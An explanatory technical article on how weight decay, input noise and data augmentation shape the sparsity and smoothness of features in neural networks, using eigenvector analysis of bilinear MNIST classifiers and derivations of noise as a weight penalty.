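# How regularisation and data augmentation affect the sparsity and smoothness of features in neural networks

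## Features, overfitting, and what sparse and smooth mean

Regularisation and data augmentation are used to help a neural network perform well on data outside its training set. Regularisation is any change to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the data, such as shifted or blurred images, with the labels unchanged. Engineers mostly use these methods to improve accuracy, but they also affect the network's features, which are the patterns it learns to respond to. Two networks can classify images about equally well while one has features that resemble pen strokes and the other has features cluttered with stray pixels. This difference matters when people try to understand a network by examining its internals.

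### Units, templates and features

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units (also called neurons), and each unit produces one number for a given input, its activation. In a simple image classifier, a unit in the first layer has one weight for every pixel. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by the matching weight and adds up the products. This sum is the dot product of the weights w and the image x:

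w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Most networks then apply a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A bilinear layer instead multiplies two such sums, which lets researchers compute its features from the weights alone. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each reducing the network's error on some of the training examples.

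The dot product compares the image with a template, which is the unit's weights. Suppose an image is a row of four pixels and a unit has weights (1, 1, −1, −1). An image lit on the left, (1, 1, 0, 0), gives 2, one lit on the right gives −2, and one lit all the way across gives 0, so the unit measures how much brighter the left half is than the right. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes units in the same way: the better the input matches the weight template, the more strongly the unit fires. In a real image classifier, one can see the template by displaying a first-layer unit's weights as a picture.

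A feature is a pattern that a network responds to, described by a direction in its weights or activations. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues considered three candidates and were not fully satisfied with any of them. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only patterns that people understand, which excludes any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. The third, which they tentatively adopted, counts properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated unit.

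Features and units need not correspond one to one. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated patterns. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with colours. If one unit stands for red and another for blue, purple can be the combination (1, 1), so two units represent three colours. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

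### MNIST and its empty border

Much of the evidence on training methods and features comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, 784 in all. LeCun, Cortes and Burges made the collection from scanned digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students, as they describe in *The MNIST Database*. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed it in the larger grid with the centre of mass of its ink in the middle.

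The procedure explains why pixels near the border are rarely lit. A digit with evenly spread ink leaves a margin of about four pixels on every side, and a four-pixel margin contains 384 of the 784 pixels, or 49%. A lopsided digit sits off centre, so some of its ink falls in the margin. Many margin pixels are therefore lit occasionally.

The centring also ties the templates to exact positions. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the original processing and found a rounding error that leaves the average digit half a pixel from the true centre. Classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test images.

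### Overfitting and the choice among solutions

A network overfits when it learns coincidences in its training set that do not hold for new data. For example, if three training images have ink in a certain corner pixel and all three happen to be fours, a large positive weight from that pixel to the answer "four" reduces the training error but is useless or harmful on any other image. When such a weight is visible in a feature, it forms an overfitting pattern. In MNIST classifiers, these patterns tend to appear near the border, where few images constrain the weights.

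Even without specks of ink, the training data leave much about the network undetermined. A pixel that is dark in every training image contributes zero to the dot product whatever its weight, so the training error doesn't depend on that weight. The hidden layers, which lie between input and output, can also change without affecting the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for a network of two linear layers, whose output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output the same for every possible input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. But it changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the hidden activations of the items in their task form the shape of an elephant, without increasing the error.

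An extra condition can remove much of the freedom in the hidden activations. Braun and colleagues found that if the sum of the squared weights must be as small as possible among the solutions with the lowest error, the data fix the hidden activations up to a rotation or reflection. But requiring a linear network to withstand noise added to its input can restrict only the product W₂W₁, through which the noise passes, and not how that product is factored into W₁ and W₂.

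Nonlinear networks can also reach nearly the same accuracy with different hidden activations. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks on MNIST. The networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned 5 to 9 first, and both then received the same further training on all ten digits. In 16 pairs the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, with both at 97% or better. Their hidden activations still differed by an average of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, and they gave different answers on about 3% of test images. For five pairs Mutlu continued the shared training for 50,000 steps, and the difference did not shrink.

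The gap in Mutlu's experiment is modest. A new linear classifier trained on the hidden activations did almost equally well on either member of a pair, provided it had enough labelled examples. Larger gaps are possible. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports classifiers of small colour photographs that perform similarly but have highly dissimilar representations, although these networks reduced each image to only two numbers before classifying it. Mutlu used neither weight decay nor augmentation, so the experiment doesn't show what those methods do. It does establish that accuracy alone doesn't determine a network's features, which regularisation and augmentation can also influence.

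### The training methods

Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at each training step. If L is the training error, η the step size and λ the strength of the decay, each weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w + λw). For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding the penalty (λ/2)Σw² to L.

Dropout sets a different random selection of units to zero at each training step. The finished network uses all its units.

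Input noise consists of random values added to the inputs during training, usually drawn independently for each pixel from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Each digit gets new noise every time it is used in training.

The augmentations that matter most here are translation, which shifts the image by a few pixels; rotation, which turns it; and blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The altered image keeps its original label, so the alteration must be small enough that the label is still correct. For example, a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 but would still be labelled as a 6.

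Data augmentation can improve accuracy substantially. In the MNIST results that LeCun and colleagues list, a network with 800 hidden units misclassifies 1.6% of test images when it trains only on the original digits. The error rate falls to 1.1% with affine distortions, such as shifts and rotations, and to 0.7% with elastic distortions, which bend the digit as if it were drawn on rubber.

### Three kinds of sparsity

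Something is sparse if most of its entries are zero or close to zero. Researchers who study features apply the word to three different things, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments.

A single feature is *spatially sparse* if it has weight on few pixels. A template for the top stroke of a 5 is spatially sparse, unlike one with some weight on every pixel.

*Spectral sparsity* concerns how many features matter. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number that gives its size. These numbers are the eigenvalues for a symmetric matrix and the closely related singular values for matrices in general. If only a few of them are far from zero, a few patterns account for nearly all of the matrix, and it has a low effective rank.

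*Activation sparsity* means that few units are active for any one image. A unit that is inactive for one digit may well be active for another.

A training method can increase one kind of sparsity and reduce another, so saying that it "makes the network sparser" can be half wrong. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that input noise on MNIST concentrated each of the leading features on fewer pixels but increased the number of features that mattered.

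Measuring sparsity takes some care, because trained weights are almost never exactly zero and a plain count of non-zero entries would return 784 for nearly every MNIST template. Pearce and colleagues used a soft count instead, for pixels and eigenvalues alike. This effective count is the square of the sum of absolute values divided by the Euclidean norm:

effective count of v = (Σ|vᵢ|)² / Σvᵢ²

| Vector | Sum of absolute values, squared | Sum of squares | Effective count |
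|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.69 | 1.03 | about 1.64 |

The last vector has four non-zero entries, but its effective count is below four because one entry dominates. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) sets out the general properties of this count. It lies between 1 and the length of the vector, and it does not change when all entries are multiplied by the same non-zero number. It never exceeds the true number of non-zero entries, and equals that number only when those entries all have the same magnitude.

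Many small weights together can greatly increase the effective count. A template with weight 1 on 50 pixels and 0.01 on the other 734 has an effective count of about 66. Raising the faint weights to 0.1 increases the count to about 266, although the 50 strong pixels would still stand out clearly in a picture.

Other measures can rank the same vectors differently. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tests fifteen of them on simple cases. One case compares (0, 1, 3, 5) with (0, 2, 3, 4). Moving one unit from the largest entry of the first vector to its smallest non-zero entry gives the second, so the first should count as sparser. Six of the fifteen measures do not rank it as sparser. The effective count does, giving about 2.3 for the first vector and 2.8 for the second.

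### Smoothness

A feature is smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar weights. One common measure is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours, which is lower for smoother features. The rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) both have an effective count of 2, but the first has a total variation of 1 because it has a single step, while the second has a total variation of 3 because it changes at every pixel. The effective count does not depend on where the weights are, so shuffling a template's pixels leaves the count unchanged.

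A feature can also be described as smooth if its high spatial frequencies are weak. Spatial frequency is the number of times a wave of light and dark repeats over a given distance. The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of such waves and gives the strength of each. Broad, gradual shapes consist mostly of low frequencies, while sharp edges and isolated pixels require high ones. The finest wave that a 28-pixel row can hold alternates at every pixel, so it repeats 14 times.

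A template can't be both maximally smooth and maximally sparse in space. One with equal weight on every pixel is perfectly smooth but not at all sparse, while one with weight on a single pixel is as sparse as possible but not smooth, because its Fourier transform contains every frequency at equal strength. Useful features fall somewhere between these extremes. A soft-edged pen stroke, for example, can be both fairly sparse and fairly smooth.

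Research on adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by small worst-case changes, suggests that smoothness and sparsity need not go together in real networks either. The studies concern convolutional networks, which slide small templates called filters across the image. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks have smoother filters on average, as measured by total variation, than ordinary networks of the same design. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary counterparts and found that the adversarially trained ones had less sparse filters. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the studies examined different networks and Gavrikov and Keuper looked only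 at filters of 3 by 3 pixels, a size at which smoothness is hard to see.

A computer can calculate sparsity and smoothness from the weights. Interpretability, meaning how well a person can understand what a feature stands for, is harder to measure, and experiments are needed to find out whether sparser or smoother features are more interpretable. Researchers have assessed it in several ways. Pearce and colleagues plotted their features and judged them by eye. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* uses NetDissect, a program that checks whether the regions where a unit responds match regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as a colour, a texture or an object. Other researchers run tests on people, for instance by asking them to predict which of two images will activate a unit more strongly.

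## Reading features and overfitting from the weights of a bilinear network

To compare how training methods affect features, researchers first need a way to find those features. In an ordinary network, this is difficult beyond the first layer. A ReLU unit passes on its sum for some images and outputs zero for others, so the effect of a weight depends on which units are active. Researchers therefore usually run many images through the network and study the activations. A bilinear layer makes this unnecessary because its output is a quadratic function of its input, which standard linear algebra can break into a list of patterns, each with a number for its importance. Pearce and colleagues applied this approach to MNIST classifiers.

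### From weights to features

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V. It multiplies the input x by each of them and then multiplies the two results entry by entry, an operation written ⊙:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Each hidden unit thus computes two dot products and outputs their product. If a is the unit's row of W and b is its row of V, the output is

(a · x)(b · x) = xᵀ(abᵀ)x

The matrix abᵀ has one row and one column for each input. Its entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ, the weight that the unit gives to the product of inputs i and j.

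The network's score for a class, such as "five", is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Adding up the units' matrices with the same weights uₖ gives one matrix for the whole class:

Q = Σ uₖaₖbₖᵀ, so that score = xᵀQx

Only the symmetric part of Q, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, affects the score. The products xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, so the score depends only on the sum Qᵢⱼ + Qⱼᵢ. Replacing Q with its symmetric part sets both entries to their average and leaves the score unchanged for every image. The discarded part, A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2, satisfies Aᵀ = −A, so xᵀAx equals its own negative and must be zero.

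The spectral theorem then applies. It states that any real symmetric matrix is a sum of terms λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, where the eigenvalues λᵢ are real numbers and the eigenvectors vᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Finding them is called diagonalising the matrix. Substituting the sum into the score gives

score = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

Each eigenvector is a template, much like the weights of an ordinary first-layer unit. It contributes its squared dot product with the input, multiplied by its eigenvalue. A match with a template counts towards the class if the eigenvalue is positive and against it if negative. The formula contains no products of different eigenvectors, so one can study each contribution separately and add them up. Keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation to Q with that number of terms. With all terms, the formula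 is exactly equivalent to the network's computation.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels and a single hidden unit computes the score, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2). The score is x₁ × 2x₂ = 2x₁x₂, which is positive only if both pixels are lit. The matrix abᵀ has a 2 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. Its symmetric part has a 1 in both the upper right and the lower left corner. The eigenvalues of this symmetric matrix are 1 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so

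score = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2

| Image | Contribution of (1, 1)/√2 | Contribution of (1, −1)/√2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first feature measures total brightness. The second responds when only one of the two pixels is lit, and its eigenvalue is negative, so this response counts as evidence against the class. Together, the two hidden weight vectors define exactly the same function as these two features, but neither vector looks like either feature.

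The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Replacing (1, −1)/√2 with (−1, 1)/√2 reverses the sign of the dot product, but squaring removes the difference. In a picture of an eigenvector with positive weights in blue and negative weights in red, swapping the two colours therefore doesn't change the feature. The colours only show which pixels have weights of the same sign. An image that overlaps strongly with either the blue region or the red region produces a large contribution, while an image that overlaps equally with both produces little, because the two parts of the dot product cancel.

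### The MNIST classifier

In the classifier that Pearce and colleagues studied, an embedding maps the 784 pixels linearly to a shorter vector, the bilinear layer processes this vector, and an output head combines the hidden units into ten scores, one per digit. The eigenvectors apply to the embedded image but can easily be converted to pixel space. If E is the embedding matrix, the dot product of an eigenvector v with the embedded image Ex equals the dot product of Eᵀv with the pixels x. Displaying Eᵀv as a 28 by 28 image therefore shows what the feature detects.

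The standard set-up trains the network with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. Training takes 20 to 100 passes through the training images in batches of 2,048. The set-up also includes weight decay of 1.0 and Gaussian input noise, so the features are already regularised.

Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction are noticeably different from zero. Pearce and colleagues found that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), describes a similar result for a smaller network with 300 eigenvalues per digit. Keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered that network's accuracy by less than 1%.

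Many of the leading features are easy to recognise. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors tend to detect evidence for another digit. For example, the first negative eigenvector for 4 covers a region where ink would usually turn the 4 into a 9. In one case that Pearce and colleagues examined, the negative features determined the result. A badly drawn 5 matched the positive features of 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, but the network classified it correctly because the negative features reduced the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8.

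Networks that start from different random weights learn similar leading features. Pearce and colleagues compared the top eigenvectors of networks of the same size using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was between 0.8 and 0.9, and generally higher for larger networks. So if changing the regularisation or another part of the training method produces a very different top eigenvector, the random starting weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison is less informative for minor eigenvectors, which are less similar between runs.

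### Large weights on rarely lit pixels

When Pearce and colleagues trained the classifier without regularisation, its top eigenvectors put large weights on certain outlying pixels. In their workshop paper, they describe such features as noisy, with large values around the edge of the image, where pixels are rarely lit. They suggest the network may be overfitting to outlier images.

A simple calculation shows why rarely lit pixels are a cheap place to do this. Suppose one training image is an unusual 5 with a speck of ink in a corner, and no other training image has ink there. A feature with eigenvalue 1 has a dot product of 1 with this image, so it adds 1 to the score for "five", but the score needs to be 3 points higher for the network to classify the image correctly. If the corner pixel has brightness 1, raising its weight from 0 to 1 increases the dot product to 2 and the contribution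 to 4. This closes the gap. The corner is dark in the other 59,999 images, so their scores don't change at all. (The altered template no longer has length 1, but the network's weights are free to grow, and diagonalising the new matrix absorbs the extra length into the eigenvalue.)

If a third of the training images have ink at a central pixel, making the same correction to that pixel's weight changes about 20,000 scores, many of them for the worse, and the errors on those images push the weight back. Nothing similar pushes back on the corner pixel's weight, because the gradient that adjusts a pixel's weight is an average over the training images, and any image without ink at that pixel contributes zero to it.

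Without weight decay, the weights for pixels that are dark in every training image keep their random initial values. These weights can make a feature look noisy, but the noise is not overfitting, because no training image influenced it. The weights can still affect the network's output if a new image has ink at one of those pixels.

The large weights near the edge affect the network's behaviour. Pearce and colleagues made an unregularised network misclassify digits by altering only outer pixels that are lit in less than 1% of images, using a pattern built from an eigenvector. This doesn't show that the weights came from single odd images, because a pixel lit in just under 1% of the training set is lit in almost 600 images, which could contain a weak but real statistical pattern. Settling this would require removing particular training images, retraining the network and checking whether the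 corresponding weights disappear.

Similar visual flaws appeared late in the training of an ordinary ReLU network. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) approximated the network with a quadratic function and diagonalised that function in the same way. The network had one hidden layer and was trained on MNIST in batches of 64. At first the top eigenvector for the digit 3 looked like noise, and then the shape of a 3 gradually emerged. The features were easiest to interpret between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, or roughly 4 to 17 passes through the data. After that the network began to overfit, and visible artefacts appeared in the eigenvector.

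The approximation explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs even at the end of training, so the method is informative about some networks that are not bilinear. But Belrose and Rigg measured this on artificial data with the same means and covariances as the MNIST classes. The unexplained variance could include some of the network's responses to unusual images. Their visual evidence comes from a single digit in one long training run.

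Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem in the bilinear classifiers. In the workshop paper, the unregularised network reached 98.05% accuracy on validation images, and a network trained with both noise and weight decay performed equally well, although its features were much cleaner.

### A task with a known answer

For ordinary digit recognition, nobody knows in advance what features a network should have. Pearce and colleagues therefore also tested the method on a task with a known rule, taken from an interpretability challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. The network must label an MNIST image "true" if it is similar to a particular handwritten 1 or to the negative of that image, with light and dark swapped, and "false" otherwise.

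A single squared dot product can compute this similarity, as the two-pixel example shows on a small scale. If the target is (1, 0), its negative is (0, 1), and the template (1, −1)/√2 gives a squared dot product of 0.5 with both. It gives 0 when both pixels are lit or both are dark. With a positive eigenvalue, a high score would then mean "true".

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and diagonalised the matrix for the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. The leading eigenvector resembled the target digit, with the opposite sign around it, and was enough to perform the task. Two other eigenvectors had small but visible eigenvalues. They sharpened the boundary between "true" and "false" for the training data, and one seemed to penalise diagonal strokes, which are not part of the rule.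 Both disappeared with stronger regularisation.

The network also needed a similarity threshold. A bilinear layer without biases can't represent a constant, because every term in its output is a product of two inputs. Pearce and colleagues added biases, which amount to an extra input that always equals 1, so the same algebra applies to the longer input vector. Without biases, the network used quadratic patterns that happened to be nearly constant in the training data in place of the threshold, and these did not generalise well.

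The method separates a general solution from overfitting most clearly in this task, because the correct rule is known. In the digit classifier, one has to judge whether a weight near the edge is an accident or a useful clue. But this task also suits the method unusually well, because its solution is a single squared template, exactly the kind of pattern that diagonalising a matrix produces. The eigenvectors may be less meaningful when the solution has many overlapping parts.

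### Features for single training examples

In a more extreme form of overfitting, a network devotes whole features to individual training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) found this in a toy network that compresses its input into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Their artificial inputs had 10,000 features, each present with a probability of 0.1%, so a typical example contained about ten. They scaled every example to the same length and varied the size of the training set.

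When Henighan and colleagues trained the network on few examples, the directions it assigned to the 10,000 features looked disordered, but the compressed training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples themselves in superposition. When trained on many examples, it represented five of the true features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

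Between these two regimes, the representations were hard to interpret. As the training set grew, the network's error on new examples rose before falling again, a pattern known as double descent. Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, replicated the main results. Jermyn's networks changed regime at different training-set sizes, and neither Jermyn nor the original team could identify why.

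Jermyn also found that changing how often features occurred shifted the point at which the network started to learn general features, while changing the strength of weight decay did not. General features emerged once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, though this pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions. In another experiment, Jermyn trained on 30,000 examples and repeated one of them five times. The network learned four general features and stored the repeated example in place of the fifth.

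These results suggest how a digit-like feature can come to include stray pixels. Thousands of MNIST images contain a stroke near the centre, so the network has enough data to learn a general template for it, but a given corner pixel may have ink in only a handful of images. The same network could then learn general patterns in the middle of the image and memorise examples at its edge.

The analogy is imperfect because the toy network reconstructs its inputs and has only two hidden dimensions, whereas the MNIST network classifies and has hundreds. Jermyn's figure of ten appearances is also far below the several hundred images in which some of the edge pixels are lit. Henighan and colleagues thought their account of overfitting was probably too simple for real networks.

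### Limits of the eigenvectors

Requiring eigenvectors to be at right angles can produce misleading features. Suppose a network on three pixels adds the squared outputs of two detectors, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which represent a short stroke at two neighbouring positions. The detectors overlap in the middle pixel, so they are not at right angles and cannot both be eigenvectors. Diagonalising the matrix instead gives eigenvectors proportional to (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), the sum and difference of the two detectors. Together they reproduce the network's output exactly, but neither represents a stroke at one position. Pearce and colleagues recognised in their workshop paper that the constraint could split one feature among several eigenvectors, and that some eigenvectors might make sense only in combination.

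One eigenvector can also represent several things, because its positive and negative parts can each trigger a response. For the digit 1, some eigenvectors contain a 1 slanting one way in blue and a 1 slanting the other way in red. Reading a feature in isolation can be misleading. In the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for "one" were all 4s, but a negative eigenvector that detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels this response.

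The method shows precisely what a network computes, but people still have to decide by eye what the resulting pictures mean. The classifiers that Pearce and colleagues studied were also shallow, and the most direct way to extend the analysis to more layers quickly becomes impractical. Each second-layer eigenvector serves as an output direction for the first layer and so has its own set of first-layer eigenvectors. For a network of width 300, two layers give 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit.

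### Deeper networks and autoencoders

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoided this growth by simplifying the connections between layers, without listing every path through the network. Their algorithm finds the most important directions, based on how the whole network uses each connection, and discards the rest. They applied it to a three-layer bilinear network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that is harder than MNIST. The network reached about 85% accuracy, and removing about 70% of its internal dimensions did not lower it.

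About 90% of the weight in the two lower layers' simplified matrices involved the constant bias input, which makes those interactions linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the final layer's top eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits. This shortcut may fail for networks whose lower layers are not nearly linear. The bilinear networks were also 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

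*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) adapts the eigenvector method to convolutional networks with only a small change. The eigenvectors become "eigenfilters", small templates that the network applies at every position in the image.

The bilinear requirement is a greater obstacle for language models because most existing ones use other layers. Pearce and colleagues converted a language model with 1.1 billion parameters to bilinear form by gradually removing the extra nonlinearity from its gated layers during further training. Its prediction error was then slightly higher than that of a model given the same extra training without the change.

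In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) developed a weight-based similarity score for bilinear networks that is unaffected by rearranging the hidden units. They tested it on an SVHN classifier they had trained to label any image with a small black diamond in one corner as a 9. Comparing the network's outputs on clean images before and after this training did not reveal the change, but the score did, and located it in the output for 9. An overfitted edge pixel is similarly hard to detect from outputs, since few test images will have ink there.

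In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained bilinear autoencoders on the activations of another network. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input from an intermediate set of features, and theirs learned to reconstruct the products of all pairs of activations. Each learned feature has its own matrix, whose eigenvectors show which directions in the activations it combines. One group of features arranged the first digits of years in a circle, which a single direction can't capture.

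In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied a later version to the language model Qwen 3.5. Features that combined several directions reconstructed the model's activations better than features limited to one direction. In these autoencoders, a change in regularisation could replace most of the individual features while leaving the information they jointly represented almost the same. When the researchers changed only the strength of the penalty that encourages sparse activations, individual features agreed by 15% to 50%, while the overall spaces that the features covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

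## How input noise removes weight from uninformative pixels

As the previous section showed, a large weight on a rarely lit pixel adds almost nothing to an unregularised network's loss. Adding random noise to every pixel of every image makes a weight on a corner pixel disturb the scores of all 60,000 MNIST images, instead of only the few with ink in that corner. Larger weights disturb the scores more. For a simple model, one can calculate exactly how much weight remains on each pixel.

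### The penalty in a linear model

Take a model with output w · x, trained to match a target y by minimising the squared error (w · x − y)². Adding noise ε to the input changes the output by w · ε, so the error becomes

(w · x − y)² + 2(w · x − y)(w · ε) + (w · ε)²

The noise averages to zero, and so does the middle term. The last term averages to wᵀSw, where S is the covariance matrix of the noise. Its entry in row i and column j is the average of εᵢεⱼ. This gives

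average error with noise = (w · x − y)² + wᵀSw

White noise is independent from pixel to pixel and has the same variance σ² everywhere. For white noise, the added term is σ²|w|², or σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so in this model white noise has the same effect as weight decay.

To see what the penalty does to a single pixel, suppose the pixels are uncorrelated, meaning that the product of any two different pixels averages to zero over the training set. One can then solve for each weight separately. Let m be the pixel's mean square (the average of x²) and c the average of xy. The part of the average error that depends on this pixel's weight w is

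mw² − 2cw + σ²w²

The expected loss is smallest at w = c/(m + σ²). Without noise, the best weight would be c/m, so the noise multiplies the weight by m/(m + σ²).

Suppose σ² is 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale where full ink is 1. A central pixel that is fully lit in a quarter of the images has m = 0.25 and keeps 0.25/0.26, or 96%, of its weight. A border pixel that is fully lit in one image out of 2,000 has m = 0.0005 and keeps 0.0005/0.0105, or 5%. A pixel that is dark in every training image has m = 0, so its weight goes to zero. Without noise or weight decay, it would keep its random initial weight.

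The same arithmetic shows why noise discourages memorisation. Suppose only one of 60,000 training images has ink in a certain corner pixel, and the model's output for that image is 3 too low. A weight of 3 on the pixel corrects the output and removes a squared error of 9, which lowers the average error by 0.00015. But with σ² = 0.01, this weight also adds 0.09 to the average error, 600 times as much as it removes. The best weight is now about 0.005.

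The fraction m/(m + σ²) depends on how much a pixel varies, not on how useful it is. Two pixels that are lit equally rarely lose the same share of their weight, even if one perfectly predicts the digit and the other is lit by chance. Noise therefore removes weight from uninformative pixels only to the extent that rarely lit pixels are uninformative, which is plausible for the border of an MNIST image but not for every dataset.

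Neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, but the same calculation works with patterns of pixels in place of single pixels. Let M be the matrix of the averages of xᵢxⱼ. Its eigenvectors are patterns that are uncorrelated in the data. Each eigenvalue μ is the pattern's power, meaning the mean square of the images' dot products with it. Noise multiplies the weight vector's component along each pattern by μ/(μ + σ²), so components along low-power patterns shrink the most. A low-power pattern can be a single border pixel or a fine checkerboard in the middle of the image.

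This helps explain why strong noise favours broad, digit-like templates. If σ² is 0.25, a single uncorrelated pixel with m = 0.25 loses half its weight. But if 50 pixels with the same m are always lit together, as in an idealised pen stroke, the pattern with equal weight on all of them has a power of 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 and keeps 98% of its weight. This is because the signal adds up across the 50 pixels while the noise largely averages out.

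### Nonlinear networks

In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), Christopher Bishop extended the linear result to nonlinear networks for small noise. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, set out the derivation. It approximates the error near each training image by its slope and curvature. For a network with output f and squared error, this gives

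average error with noise ≈ (f − y)² + σ²|∇f|² + σ²(f − y)Δf

The gradient ∇f gives the output's sensitivity to each pixel, and the Laplacian Δf measures the output's curvature as the sum of its second derivatives. In a linear model, the gradient is w and the Laplacian is zero, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

The term σ²|∇f|² is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method that penalises steep or large solutions. It discourages the network's output from changing sharply when any pixel changes slightly. The curvature term can be positive or negative. Bishop left it out, arguing that it vanishes at an optimum, where the errors f − y cancel out. But it need not vanish earlier in training or in a network that fits the data badly. Jacobsen and colleagues cite later work that found the omitted term can strongly affect the shape of the error surface.

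The penalty also takes a different form in classifiers, which usually minimise cross-entropy, a measure of how little probability the network gives to the correct class. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived this version. With two classes, it reduces to

(σ²/2) × p(1 − p) × |∇d|²

where d is the difference between the two scores and p is the predicted probability of one class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% certain. Noise therefore has most effect on images that the network finds doubtful, and a network can lower the penalty by becoming more confident as well as by becoming less sensitive.

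Camuto and colleagues tested how much of the effect of noise such a penalty explains. They trained networks on photographs of house numbers, some with noise of variance 0.1 in every layer except the last and others with the penalty instead. The error on test images followed a similar course in both, so the penalty seems to capture most of the important effects of noise at this strength.

### The penalty in a bilinear network

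A bilinear layer needs no small-noise approximation, because its score xᵀQx is exactly quadratic. With noise, the score becomes

(x + ε)ᵀQ(x + ε) = xᵀQx + 2εᵀQx + εᵀQε

For white Gaussian noise, the term 2εᵀQx has variance 4σ²|Qx|². The term εᵀQε equals Σλᵢ(vᵢ · ε)², where the dot products vᵢ · ε are independent Gaussian values with variance σ². The square of such a value has variance 2σ⁴, so the whole term has variance 2σ⁴Σλᵢ². The two terms are uncorrelated because their product contains only odd powers of the noise, which average to zero. This gives

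variance added by noise = 4σ²|Qx|² + 2σ⁴Σλᵢ²

The noise also shifts the average score by σ²Σλᵢ, but this shift is the same for every image.

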